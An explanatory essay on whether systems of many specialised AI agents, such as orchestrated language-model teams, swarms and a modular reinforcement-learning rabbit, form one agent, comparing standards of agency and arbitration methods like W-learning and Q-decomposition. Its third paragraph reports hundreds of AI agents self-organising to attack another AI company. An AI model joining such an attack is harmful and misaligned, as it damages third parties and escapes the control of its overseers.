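# Whether a system of many specialised AI agents can be an agent in its own right

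## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

An agent is, roughly, something that acts for goals of its own. People are the standard example. Many AI systems consist of specialised parts with no single decision-maker among them, and some process determines from moment to moment which part controls what the system does. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can be an agent in its own right, whether or not its parts are agents too.

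One present-day example is the Research system from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. Anthropic describes it as a lead agent that coordinates the work and delegates to specialised subagents running in parallel. Each of these agents is a language model (a program that learned from text to produce text) with tools attached. A component that does the lead agent's job is called an orchestrator. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) examines a variant in which a manager agent can also review the workers' output and send it back. Giving the manager this power increased the number of tokens used (the units of text a model processes) by 51.5% and improved no measure of quality, so a manager's position at the top of the hierarchy is weak evidence of how much it contributes.

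In the other example, which has no leader, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that they formed teams and divided up the work unprompted, and called themselves a "collective" or a "swarm". "Swarm" has become the name for a large group of AI agents working at once, usually without a permanently assigned leader. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, the AI safety researcher David Scott Krueger compares such a group to a colony of bees, which he thinks may be "better viewed as having one single mind". The agents' readiness to cooperate came at least partly from their training. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has explained that the company trains some of its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging each other and encourages them to reach objectives together.

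Many real systems fall somewhere between the two. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a solution to a problem about the equations of fluid motion, produced by about 10,000 agents running at once. The agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages. But staff chose which version of the problem each group would attack, encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used another AI tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas and feed them back in as prompts. Systems given the same kind of task can also be organised differently. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* describes game tests in which the researchers thought that one company's agents behaved like a hive, while the other company's had a single leader and made decisions more or less democratically.

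The agents in each of these systems can be counted in different ways. Anthropic's team could be one agent, the lead, with the specialists as its instruments. It could be many agents, one for each language model working on an assignment. Or the team could itself be a further agent, which pursues the user's research question even though no single member handles all of it. A swarm without a leader could be many separate agents, one agent spread over many processes, or both at once. People often talk about companies and governments as both. A group agent is a collective that itself meets the conditions for agency, in addition to its members meeting them.

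### A rabbit with two modules

It is easier to define terms first for a toy system than for a team of language models, whose parts are complicated and may well be agents already. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a simulated rabbit on a five-by-five grid, in a world adapted from earlier work by Sprague and Ballard. The rabbit can move north, south, east or west. There is food on one square and a wolf on another. When the rabbit eats, new food appears elsewhere. If the wolf catches it, the rabbit dies and reappears in a new place.

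Two modules, FindFood and AvoidWolf, share this one body. A module is a part of a system that handles one kind of task or need. The split makes learning easier. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any of 25 squares, which gives 15,625 possible situations. FindFood only has to track the rabbit and the food, and AvoidWolf only the rabbit and the wolf, so each has only 625 situations to learn.

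Both modules learn from reward, a number that a learning system receives after an action and learns to increase over time. FindFood receives 1.0 when the rabbit eats and −0.1 for every step when it doesn't. AvoidWolf receives −1.0 when the rabbit meets the wolf and 0.1 for every step when it doesn't. Simpkins and Isbell intend the −0.1 to represent growing hunger, though the penalty is the same at every step and FindFood keeps no record of when the rabbit last ate.

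A module learns Q-values. A Q-value is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation, with later rewards usually counting for less. In the rabbit experiments, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. If the food is two squares to the north, going north brings a reward of −0.1 now and a meal worth 1.0 on the next step. Ignoring everything after the meal, the Q-value of "north" is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.8. Going south first delays the meal until the fourth step, so the Q-value of "south" is only about 0.46. FindFood therefore ranks north above south. Its top-ranked actions for all 625 situations form a policy, a rule that says which action to take in each situation.

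FindFood and AvoidWolf are also sub-agents, meaning modules that have their own goal or reward and prefer some actions to others. A module that only reported the wolf's position would not be a sub-agent, because it would have no preference about what to do. Calling a module a sub-agent leaves open whether it is an agent in any fuller sense.

If the wolf is now just beyond the food, FindFood prefers north and AvoidWolf prefers south, but the rabbit can make only one move. Arbitration is any process that settles which sub-agent's preference, or which mixture of preferences, determines what the whole does. Here "the whole" is the rabbit, meaning the system of modules considered as one candidate agent. Some systems add up the modules' Q-values and take the action with the highest total. Simpkins and Isbell instead use an arbitrator, a separate component that picks a module and lets it choose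 the move. Their arbitrator also learns, using its own reward, LiveLongProsper, which is 1.0 for finding food, 0.5 for a step on which the rabbit avoids the wolf without eating, and 0 for meeting the wolf.

If AvoidWolf won every dispute, the rabbit would be safe and would eat only by luck. Priority modulation is the remedy: the weight that each sub-agent gets changes as needs, circumstances or past results change. In the rabbit's case the arbitrator learns to hand the decision to AvoidWolf when the wolf is close and to FindFood when it is comfortably distant. The control system in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) does something smoother. Four controllers, for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring, each propose a movement together with a priority $p$, and an arbiter converts the priorities into weights:

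$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{p_j}}{\sum_k e^{p_k}}$$

It then blends the four proposals in those proportions, and a last stage turns the blend into a movement. If "avoid" has a priority of 2 and the others have 0, "avoid" gets about 71% of the weight and each of the others just under 10%. When its priority drops back to 0, all four get 25%. The system recomputes these numbers at every step from what it senses and remembers.

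Finally, coherence means that the choices of the whole system are consistent, so that they do not cycle or undo one another. A rabbit that keeps stepping towards the food and then retreating from the wolf may have two sensible modules and still get nothing done.

### Where the question comes from

In 1962 the AI pioneer Allen Newell wrote that a problem-solving program should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net". *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) quotes the line as the conventional view of its day and traces how Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, at MIT, came to reject it. In the late 1960s they and their students built a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand that copied structures made of children's blocks. The robot needed hundreds of small programs, with names such as Move, See and Grasp, and Minsky recalled that no single method ever worked well by itself.

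By 1977, when Minsky published *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, this experience had become a theory of the mind as an organised society of very simple agents that communicate with one another. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), he sets out to show that one can build a mind from many little parts, "each mindless by itself", but adds that the parts have to join up in certain very special ways. In a paper from the 1970s that Singh quotes, Minsky attributes even the overall coherence of a personality to interactions among parts, some of which act while others criticise or censor.

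Minsky's vocabulary can mislead a modern reader. He used "agent" to mean any component of a mental process that is simple enough to understand, and "agency" to mean a society of such components. Here, agency means the capacity to act for goals of one's own. Singh also notes that many of Minsky's agencies can pass for single agents if one ignores what is inside them and considers only their external effects. That standard is very easy to meet, since the rabbit counts as one agent whenever someone views it from outside. Engineers also use the word loosely. Simpkins and Isbell define an agent as "an arbitrator plus a list of modules", which is a good convention for writing software but doesn't establish whether such a system has agency.

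Rodney Brooks reached a related idea through robotics, also in 1986. His mobile robots ran layers of simple behaviour, such as avoiding objects, wandering and exploring, in parallel and without a central planner. Some layers could override others. Robots built this way included Herbert, which collected soda cans, and Genghis, which walked on six legs. Brooks held that intelligence is in the eye of the observer, who watches how the robot copes with its surroundings and does not usually call any one layer intelligent. His robots made it hard to argue that behaviour needs a planner to look purposeful. People still disagree about whether such robots have purposes or only look as if they do.

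### The two positions

Some hold that arbitration with changing priorities makes the parts one agent. The rabbit's modules share one body, so something has to resolve their conflicts, and it does so differently as the wolf comes and goes. Someone who had never heard of FindFood or AvoidWolf would probably predict the rabbit best by supposing that it wants to eat and to stay alive, and on this view that is almost the only evidence we have when we call an animal an agent. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how engineers organise teams of language models, comes close to this position. It defines "system intelligence" as the ability to coordinate components "into a coherent, adaptive whole that pursues a shared objective". This is an engineering aim, and the survey does not claim that a system which achieves it is thereby an agent, but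 the case for one agent rests on coherence, adaptation and a shared objective.

Others reply that selecting among modules is not enough to make a system an agent. A railway junction sends trains down different tracks as the signals change, but nobody thinks it wants the trains to arrive. The rabbit's arbitrator is more sophisticated because it learns, but every move the rabbit makes still comes from one of the modules. Simpkins and Isbell list this as a limitation of their method, because the best move in a situation may be one that no module chooses. The system does contain a balance between food and safety, in the LiveLongProsper reward, but a programmer wrote those numbers. People who hold this view usually require the whole system to have goals of its own before they call it an agent, and they doubt that selecting among modules, however often or well, gives it such goals.

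### Two other questions, and the order of the judgement

Whether the whole is an agent and whether it is conscious are different questions, though they are easy to confuse. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. We can call a company an agent because it can plan a takeover and carry it through, without supposing that it feels anything. If a swarm turned out to be one agent, we would still need a separate argument to show that it has experiences. Some philosophers think that real agency requires consciousness, but that is a claim about which standard of agency to adopt, and they have to defend it as such.

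People also confuse whether a system is an agent with whether its members are. Either can be true without the other. If Minsky is right, mindless parts can make a mind, while the passengers on a bus are all agents but usually do not form one together. So a swarm may have no goals even if each member pursues goals competently, and the rabbit may have goals even though FindFood is crude. The distinction matters most for systems of language models, whose members are so capable that an observer may credit the group with what individuals did.

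The judgement has to begin with a standard of agency, because the same rabbit can pass under a lenient definition and fail under a strict one. The next step is to establish how the system arbitrates among its parts, and whether it has an arbitrator at all. One can then check whether changing priorities make the whole adapt to its circumstances, and then whether its choices are consistent with one another. It is fair to weigh the objection that all of this is still mere selection only after these checks, because the objection is most interesting against a system that has passed both. The reply depends on whether the whole has goals that its parts and its designer do not fully account for, which needs a separate test. Groups of language-model agents come last, because their arbitration may have no designer, and an investigator has to find it before assessing it.

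## Choosing a standard of agency

An agent is roughly something that acts for goals of its own, but this definition leaves open what it takes to have a goal and what makes a goal one's own. Four standards answer these questions differently. They are easiest to compare on concrete cases, such as the rabbit, a company and a team of language models like Anthropic's. A thermostat and a keyword router are simpler cases at the lower end of the range. The thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than its setting and off when the room is warm enough. The router is a program that only chooses which component acts. It scans each incoming message for certain words, and sends a message containing "refund" to a billing assistant and one containing "password" to technical support.

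### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test of agency that doesn't require looking inside the system. A system is an agent if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) quotes his criterion, which covers anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from that stance. People and complex animals pass the test. A volcano fails because we can predict its behaviour better from physical laws than from any goals we might attribute to it.

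One point in the test's favour is that people already judge animals this way. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) adds that talk of goals is useful because it compresses a long description into a short one that still predicts well. A full description of the rabbit would list FindFood's preferred action in 625 situations, AvoidWolf's in another 625, and the arbitrator's choices between them. The single sentence "It goes for the food unless the wolf is close" probably predicts most of the same moves.

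The value of the stance, however, depends on who is predicting. A programmer who can see the rabbit's tables can work out each move without mentioning goals, while a visitor watching the screen can't. It would be odd if whether the rabbit is an agent depended on who was watching. The stance can also be applied to a system with parts at two levels. We can suppose that the rabbit wants to eat and survive, or that FindFood wants food, AvoidWolf wants distance, and the arbitrator picks which of them controls the rabbit. The description with two agents is longer, but it also predicts when the rabbit dithers. Dennett's criterion helps us choose between describing a system by its goals and by its mechanism, but it gives little help in deciding whether the system is one agent or two.

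### Representations and motivations

List agrees that successful interpretation is good evidence of agency, but denies that it is what agency consists in. He builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit, another philosopher of group agency, and gives three conditions that a system has to satisfy whether or not anyone is watching:

- It has representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs").
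- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals").
- It can act on its environment in pursuit of its goals, in line with its beliefs.

List gives the example of going to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. Philosophers call this kind of account functional because it concerns what states such as beliefs and desires do, whatever they are made of. List thinks brains, electronics and organised groups of people can all support such states. He suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social.

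One could object that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is only shorthand for what its managers intend. List replies that economists explain firms, and political scientists explain states, with the same models of goal-directed choice that they apply to individuals. If we can't explain a firm's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one, just as the role of gravity in our best physics is a reason to believe in gravity. The reason is provisional because the theories that treat firms as agents could turn out to be wrong.

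This argument also implies that the pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. Workers on strike cooperate and may even share intentions, but List still locates the agency in the individual workers. So cooperation is not enough for group agency, and a swarm does not meet the standard just by dividing up its work. Members of a group agent can still disagree bitterly about what the group should do, provided that we need the group's own goals to explain its behaviour.

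Pettit sets a more definite standard in *How to Tell If a Group Is an Agent* (2014). He argues that people who want to construct a group with the rationality any agent needs must give it an identity and integrity of its own. Taking a vote on every question isn't a reliable way to do this, since majority judgements can contradict each other. Pettit also holds that the group agents we recognise can make contracts and commitments, as people can. This gives a practical way to tell a company from a crowd of pedestrians, which can't sign a contract as a group.

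Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds a puzzle in how a group agent forms. For Pettit, a set of individuals becomes a group agent when it "gets its act together" by undertaking to reason as a collective. But undertaking something looks like an action, so the set would have to be an agent already. An engineered team avoids this puzzle fairly easily, because a designer can set up its collective reasoning from outside. No designer does this for a swarm that organises itself, but its organisation might emerge gradually from what individual members do, without the group ever deciding to become an agent.

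The weakness of the functional account is that very simple systems can satisfy it. A thermostat has a sensor reading that tracks the temperature, a setting for the target temperature, and a switch that acts on the difference. List allows agents to be very simple and says that some systems with limited capacities may be better viewed as advanced tools, but his three conditions don't define the boundary between the two. Anyone who wants to exclude the thermostat has to add a view about what counts as a belief or a goal.

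### Self-maintenance

A system could have goals in List's sense even if someone else supplied them and decided where the system begins and ends. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) think that this is not enough for agency. They complain that most definitions of an agent use words such as "action" and "goal" without explaining them. They hope it is uncontroversial to describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a specific environment, and they derive three conditions from this description.

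Barandiaran and his co-authors call the first of these individuality, meaning that the system must define its own boundary. A table, pen, lamp and computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them. They say researchers usually call a robot an agent because its parts move together and its performance looks useful or coherent to an observer. They cite the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that people give an artefact its identity, whereas a living thing has an identity of its own. They also argue that relying on an observer to draw the boundary doesn't help, because the observer is an agent too, so a second observer would have to draw the first observer's boundary, and so on without end.

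The next condition is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is the source of its activity and doesn't merely undergo outside forces. This is hard to make precise. One possible test is whether the system supplies the energy for what it does, as a cell does when it pumps ions across its membrane, but a gliding bird seems to be acting even though the wind carries it and it steers with very small movements. Another is whether changes inside the system precede changes in its surroundings in a statistically significant way, but the usual measures of this depend on assumptions about the data that may not hold.

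Barandiaran and colleagues hold that "sub-systemic modules" must not drive an agent to act, because the whole would then be subordinate to a local mechanism. This is close to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's view that an action has to come from the agent as a whole. When the rabbit's arbitrator hands control to AvoidWolf, AvoidWolf alone determines the move, which looks like the kind of control they object to. But their objection is to a mechanism that works in isolation, so it might not apply to a system whose arbitration takes every module into account.

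The remaining condition, normativity, is that the system regulates its activity by norms. Combining the three, Barandiaran and colleagues define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. Their model case is a primitive cell. If the cell stops pumping ions, it may burst, so its pumping can go well or badly for the cell itself, whatever anyone thinks about it. They do not restrict agency to living things, but they want any artificial agent to have the same kind of organisation. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, develops the idea into a history from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, in which goals replace mere equilibria.

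The self-maintenance standard explains better than any other here what makes a goal one's own. But almost no existing machine meets it, and it isn't obvious why something has to sustain itself to have goals. A chess program depends on people for electricity, yet it can pursue checkmate with great persistence. List points out that parents do a great deal to shape their child, and the adult child is still a separate agent, so a designer's part in a system's history doesn't show that the system's conduct is really the designer's. A defender of self-maintenance could reply that things mattered to the child from the beginning, while nothing has ever mattered to the chess program. Much of the disagreement about artificial agents is over whether that reply is right.

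### Internal capacities

Other researchers look at what a system's architecture enables it to do. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026, define an agent as a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency. They list seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

1. representing the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours available to it;
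2. having or acquiring goals, and directing resources at them;
3. expecting more value from some behaviours than from others;
4. selecting and starting a behaviour on that or some other basis;
5. planning sequences of actions and monitoring progress;
6. learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened;
7. doing all this more or less without outside control.

Each system then has a profile instead of a single score. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost no agency, because it only starts a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva has a little more. It can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room has a similarly limited profile. Chai and Railton see no good reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum are agents of a limited kind, since the best explanation of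 their movement is that they use what they sense to accomplish something. A grain of sand might follow the same path as the larva, but only because the current carried it.

This approach lets us say what a system lacks without first deciding whether it is "really" an agent. It also treats self-chosen goals as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton note that people still supply most of the goals of current AI systems, and that the systems themselves mainly form sub-goals and plans. But a profile of capacities sets no threshold for agency, and it is hard to rank a system that plans well but never learns against one that learns but can't plan. The list also doesn't specify which capacities belong to a whole and which belong only to its members. Chai and Railton say that an organised group can be composed of agents and also be capable of agency itself, so they clearly don't think the members' capacities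 alone determine whether the group is an agent.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) offers a stricter test of architecture. An agent must be able to change the information it receives in a way that is qualitative and non-invertible (the input can't be recovered from the output), and the change must itself be adaptable over time. The keyword router's change is non-invertible, because nobody can reconstruct a customer's message from the fact that it went to billing, but it isn't adaptable, because the router always applies the same word list. The rabbit seems to pass while its arbitrator is still learning, but it is less clear whether it passes once training stops and its policy is fixed. The paper proposes the condition as necessary but not sufficient, so it can rule systems out but can't show that the rabbit is an agent.

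### Five systems under the four standards

List, Chai and Railton all count firms as agents. Most of the other entries below come from applying the conditions to the case.

| System | Intentional stance | Functional account | Self-maintenance | Internal capacities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely: a one-line rule predicts it just as well | Yes, if a reading and a setting count as a belief and a goal | No: its owner chose the target | Almost none |
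| Keyword router | No: its word list predicts everything | No: it has no state for how things should be | No | Almost none |
| Rabbit | Yes, within its small world | Yes, if the arbitrator's learned values count as a goal | No: a programmer drew its boundary and wrote its rewards | Low profile, with expectation and learning but little planning |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Unclear: it helps to sustain itself, but the law also defines it | High profile |
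| Language-model team | Yes, while it works on a task | Unclear: the goal and the plan may belong to the lead agent alone | No: its work does not keep it in existence | High profile, if the capacities belong to the team |

The keyword router fails every standard, so choosing which component acts is not enough for agency under any of them. The rabbit's arbitrator also chooses which component acts, but it bases the choice on learned estimates of how well things will go for the rabbit. On the functional account, those estimates distinguish the rabbit from the router.

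The rabbit no longer counts as an agent under the self-maintenance standard, which requires a boundary and norms of its own. It reappears after every death, so failing to avoid the wolf puts only its running total of reward at risk. The thermostat also fails, because a cold room does it no harm. A company is harder to classify. It pays its staff with the money they earn for it, and it can replace and outlive all of them. But other people give it its legal identity, and Jonas described the identity of artefacts in the same way.

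For the language-model team, it is hard to say who has the beliefs and goals. If the lead agent holds the whole plan and the specialists only carry out its instructions, the lead's beliefs and goals explain everything the team does, and there is no need for a further agent. If the specialists' findings keep redirecting the work in ways no single member tracks, it becomes harder to explain the team's behaviour without treating the team as an agent. The team fares worse under Pettit's criterion. A company can sign a contract this year and answer for it next year, but a team that disbands when the user gets an answer can't keep a promise after that.

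### Does agency depend on the observer's frame?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) offers an explanation for why such verdicts vary. It argues that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments that an observer has to make before answering the question, and that the choice of these commitments is arbitrary. The paper supports this by arguing that each property it considers essential to agency depends on such a choice.

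Individuality is one of these properties, and they observe that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. We could draw the rabbit's boundary around the arbitrator and both modules, or around the arbitrator alone, which would make FindFood and AvoidWolf part of the arbitrator's environment. We could also draw a wider boundary that includes the code that hands out rewards. Whether an agent is the source of its actions also depends on the frame. If our causal model of the rabbit starts with its learned values, a step north originates in the rabbit. If the model includes the programmer who chose the rewards, we can trace that step back to the programmer.

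*Agency in Physics* (2020) similarly argues that to call something an agent is to describe it while ignoring some of its physical links to everything else. A textbook might describe a person who compresses a gas by pushing a piston as an agent, but a mass of air that the wind pushes downhill can compress a gas too. On this view, we call the person an agent because our account of the gas leaves out whatever physical causes led the person to push.

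The sciences already work with different frames. Hallgren's main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism without a nervous system that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A control theorist can model it with an equation for each segment of its network of tubes:

$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt} = \alpha(\rho_i^{*} - \rho_i) + \beta \sum_{j \in N(i)} (\rho_j - \rho_i)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the density of living material in segment $i$, and $\rho_i^{*}$ is a target density related to the available nutrients. The term with $\alpha$ works like a thermostat and pulls the segment towards its target, while the term with $\beta$ describes flow between the segment and its neighbours, $N(i)$. No quantity in the equation stands for the maze or for a goal of the whole organism. Developmental biologists, as Hallgren describes them, treat the regions of the mould as "competent sub-agents"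 and write the goal of the whole as

$$G_{\text{system}} = f(g_1, g_2, \ldots, g_n, C)$$

where the $g$'s are local goals and $C$ is whatever coordinates them, which is roughly what arbitration does in an AI system. This formula takes it for granted that the whole has a goal, so it can't be used to prove that it has one. Cognitive scientists would probably deny that the mould is an agent at all, because it has no working memory and no mental representation of a goal. Hallgren's conclusion is that each description is useful for different predictions and that none of them is simply wrong.

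Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, go further and say that agency is not a property of an individual system. They think people attribute it to one another, and to machines, in particular social settings, and that we should study when and why they do so. They also worry that if the public accepts that AI models are agents, the companies that make them may find it easier to shift the blame for what the models do. List has the opposite worry. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 and killed almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet no one was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List thinks treating the company itself as a responsible agent might have closed that gap in responsibility.

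Barandiaran and colleagues would dispute the claim about frames, since they think that a real agent draws its own boundary and an observer can only recognise it. Their regress argument raises some difficulty for Abel and colleagues, who seem to need an observer in order to have a frame. But Abel and colleagues could accept that the observer, too, is an agent only relative to some frame. They could also ask why self-maintenance, and not some other process, should fix the boundary. The cell is a good reason to think that some boundaries are much less arbitrary than others, but it doesn't show that every question about agency has to use that kind of boundary.

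Even if agency depends on the frame, claims about it can still be wrong. Speed depends on a frame too, and someone who says a train is doing 50 kilometres an hour relative to the track can be mistaken. Once we have drawn the rabbit's boundary and said what would count as a goal, it is a matter of fact whether the rabbit changes course when the wolf approaches and whether its choices fit together. People can also argue about which frame suits a purpose. A frame that predicts a swarm's next move may be a poor one for deciding who should pay for the damage. Some verdicts stay the same across many frames. Verdicts about the company mostly do, but the verdict on the language-model team depends heavily on whether we draw the boundary around the lead or around everyone.

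The functional account is the best place to start in deciding whether many parts make one agent, with an addition from List's argument about firms that the beliefs and goals of the whole must explain something that those of its parts, taken separately, do not. The intentional stance alone makes it too easy to find an agent at whatever level one is looking. Requiring self-maintenance would exclude the rabbit and the language-model team before anyone had examined how their parts work together, though anyone who accepts that requirement should count a system that passes the functional test as goal-directed but not yet as an agent. Chai and Railton's list is a useful checklist alongside the functional account, as long as we check whether the whole has each capacity or only a member does.

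## Identifying how the system chooses between its parts

Two rabbits could have identical FindFood and AvoidWolf modules and still behave differently, because one chooses between them by a fixed ranking and the other by adding up their Q-values. So we can't tell from the modules alone how the whole system will behave, or whether it has goals that the modules' goals don't explain. We also need to know the rule for choosing between modules, and in particular where the system stores its priorities, who or what set them, and whether the system can change them.

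Suppose the rabbit is at the southern edge of its grid, so it can only go east, north or west. The food is to the east and the wolf is near it. The two modules have learned these Q-values:

| | East | North | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindFood | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| AvoidWolf | −1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

FindFood and AvoidWolf rank the moves in exactly opposite orders. Four simple rules of arbitration, applied to these same numbers, produce three different moves.

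### Fixed priority

Under the simplest rule, the programmer ranks the modules in advance, and the system follows the highest-ranking one that has anything to do. If AvoidWolf ranks first, the rabbit goes west. It would still go west if the food were worth 50, because FindFood's numbers make no difference.

Humphrys's *W-learning* uses a two-layer example to show roughly how Brooks's layered robots worked. "Avoid All Things" controls the robot whenever the layer above it, "Look For Food", is idle. The lower layers form a working robot by themselves, so an engineer can remove the upper ones without breaking anything.

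Under a fixed ranking, different modules can still act at different times. If AvoidWolf goes idle when the wolf is out of sight, FindFood takes over, so the rabbit forages in peace and flees when the wolf comes near. The ranking stays the same throughout, even though the rabbit's priorities seem to change, and it would be the same for a starving rabbit as for a well-fed one. An engineer set the priorities by ordering the layers, and the robot can't alter them.

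A good ranking is also hard to write. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, tried to write one for a simulated house robot that has to put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way, vacuum and recharge. His hand-written program responded to people only when there was no fire, and to dirt only when there was neither a fire nor a person. He found that the best strategy did not follow a strict hierarchy, because the robot does better if it partly satisfies one goal on the way to another.

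### Obeying the largest Q-value

In a winner-take-all system, each module puts forward its preferred action with a number attached, and the system carries out the action with the largest number. The simplest version uses the Q-value as the number:

$$k = \arg\max_i \; Q_i(x, a_i)$$

Here $x$ is the situation, $a_i$ is the action that module $i$ prefers, and $k$ is the winning module, the one with the largest Q-value for its preferred action. FindFood's best value is 1.0 and AvoidWolf's is 0.5, so the rabbit goes east, towards the wolf. The rule ignores AvoidWolf's value of −1.0 for that move because it compares only the values that modules assign to their own preferred actions. Humphrys calls this "Maximize the Best Happiness".

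In his example of what the rule misses, one module values two actions at 1.1 and 1.0, while another values them at 0 and 0.9. The rule selects the first action because 1.1 is the largest value, although the second action would have given the second module 0.9 instead of 0 and reduced the first module's value by only 0.1.

### Bidding by loss

Humphrys designed W-learning to avoid this. A module's bid, its weight $W$, is the amount it loses when the system obeys another module instead. If all the modules choose among the same actions, the system can calculate the bids directly:

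$$W_i = Q_i(x, a_i) - Q_i(x, a_k)$$

where $a_k$ is the action of the module currently in the lead. If FindFood leads, the rabbit goes east, and AvoidWolf loses 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5. If AvoidWolf leads, the rabbit goes west, and FindFood loses 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. AvoidWolf has more to lose, so the rabbit goes west. Humphrys (1997), in a thesis also titled *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as a "Minimize the Worst Unhappiness" strategy.

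This direct version is called Negotiated W-learning because the modules settle on a leader in rounds before each move. The system starts with a random leader whose bid is 0. The other modules work out their losses under the leader's action. If the largest loss exceeds the leader's bid, the module with that loss takes the lead, and that loss becomes its bid. The rounds continue until no module can take over. For example, if FindFood starts as leader, AvoidWolf replaces it because its loss of 1.5 exceeds 0. FindFood's loss of 0.8 is then too small to regain the lead. In Humphrys's test, the house robot had eight modules and could have needed nine rounds, but it averaged 2.3.

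The original form of W-learning doesn't assume that a module can evaluate the other modules' actions. The module learns its bid from what happens to it. After each step, every module that the system did not obey makes this update:

$$W_i(x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,W_i(x) + \alpha\left[Q_i(x,a_i) - \left(r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_i(y,b)\right)\right]$$

The square brackets contain the value predicted for the module's own action minus the value it got. The value it got is its reward $r_i$ plus the best value predicted from the next situation $y$, which counts for slightly less because it comes later ($\gamma$ is 0.9 for the rabbit). The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much one experience changes the bid.

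Suppose $\alpha$ = 0.5, both bids start at 0, and the rabbit keeps returning to the same position. FindFood happens to lead the first time, so the rabbit goes east and AvoidWolf's bid rises to 0.75, half of its loss of 1.5. AvoidWolf now leads and the rabbit goes west. On each further visit FindFood loses 0.8, and its bid climbs through 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 to 0.775, which is enough to retake the lead. The rabbit goes east once more, and AvoidWolf's bid rises to 1.125. FindFood's bid can never exceed 0.8, so AvoidWolf keeps the lead from then on. The leader's bid stays fixed while it leads. If the leader updated its bid too, its loss would be zero every time, so its bid would fall until another module overtook it, and the lead would never settle.

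Once all the contests are over, each situation has an owner. Humphrys simulated a robot that had to carry food to a nest while avoiding a predator. In one of the best versions, the food module owned 49% of the situations, the nest module 35% and the predator module 16%. Although nobody had programmed the robot to find food and then take it home, the food module controlled the robot nearly all the time that it carried nothing. As soon as the robot picked up food, the food module's bids fell below zero and the nest module took over until the robot had delivered the food.

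Somebody still had to set the size of each module's rewards, though, and those sizes determine the priorities. If a programmer halves AvoidWolf's rewards, its Q-values halve too. AvoidWolf still ranks the moves in the same order, but its loss drops from 1.5 to 0.75, just below FindFood's 0.8, and the rabbit goes east. Humphrys found suitable sizes with a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations, scores them with a formula he chose, and breeds new ones from the best. When he made each encounter with the predator count a hundred times as much as a piece of food, the search produced rewards that gave the predator module control in 63% of situations. So the robot can adjust its bids through experience, which is a form of priority modulation, but it can't adjust the rewards those bids are based on.

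### Adding the Q-values

Neither kind of winner-take-all rule would ever send the rabbit north, because north is nobody's first choice. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, have each sub-agent report its Q-value for every action, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest total:

$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_i Q_i(x, a)$$

East scores 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, west scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and north scores 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the rabbit goes north. This is a better candidate for a decision of the whole than east or west would be, because neither module scored north highest. But it is still just the sum of the two modules' scores.

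The sum is only as good as the numbers that go into it. FindFood's 1.0 for east could mean two things. It could be what FindFood will get if the rabbit goes east and FindFood also chooses every later move, or what it will get if the rabbit goes east and then behaves as it really does, which includes running from the wolf. The standard method, Q-learning, produces the first number. It updates the Q-value towards

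$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(y, b)$$

which uses the best next action for that module, even if the system will never take it. Another method, Sarsa, updates towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(y, b')$$

where $b'$ is the action the whole system actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars show that if every sub-agent learns by Sarsa, the sum leads to the best policy for the whole, while if each learns by Q-learning it does not.

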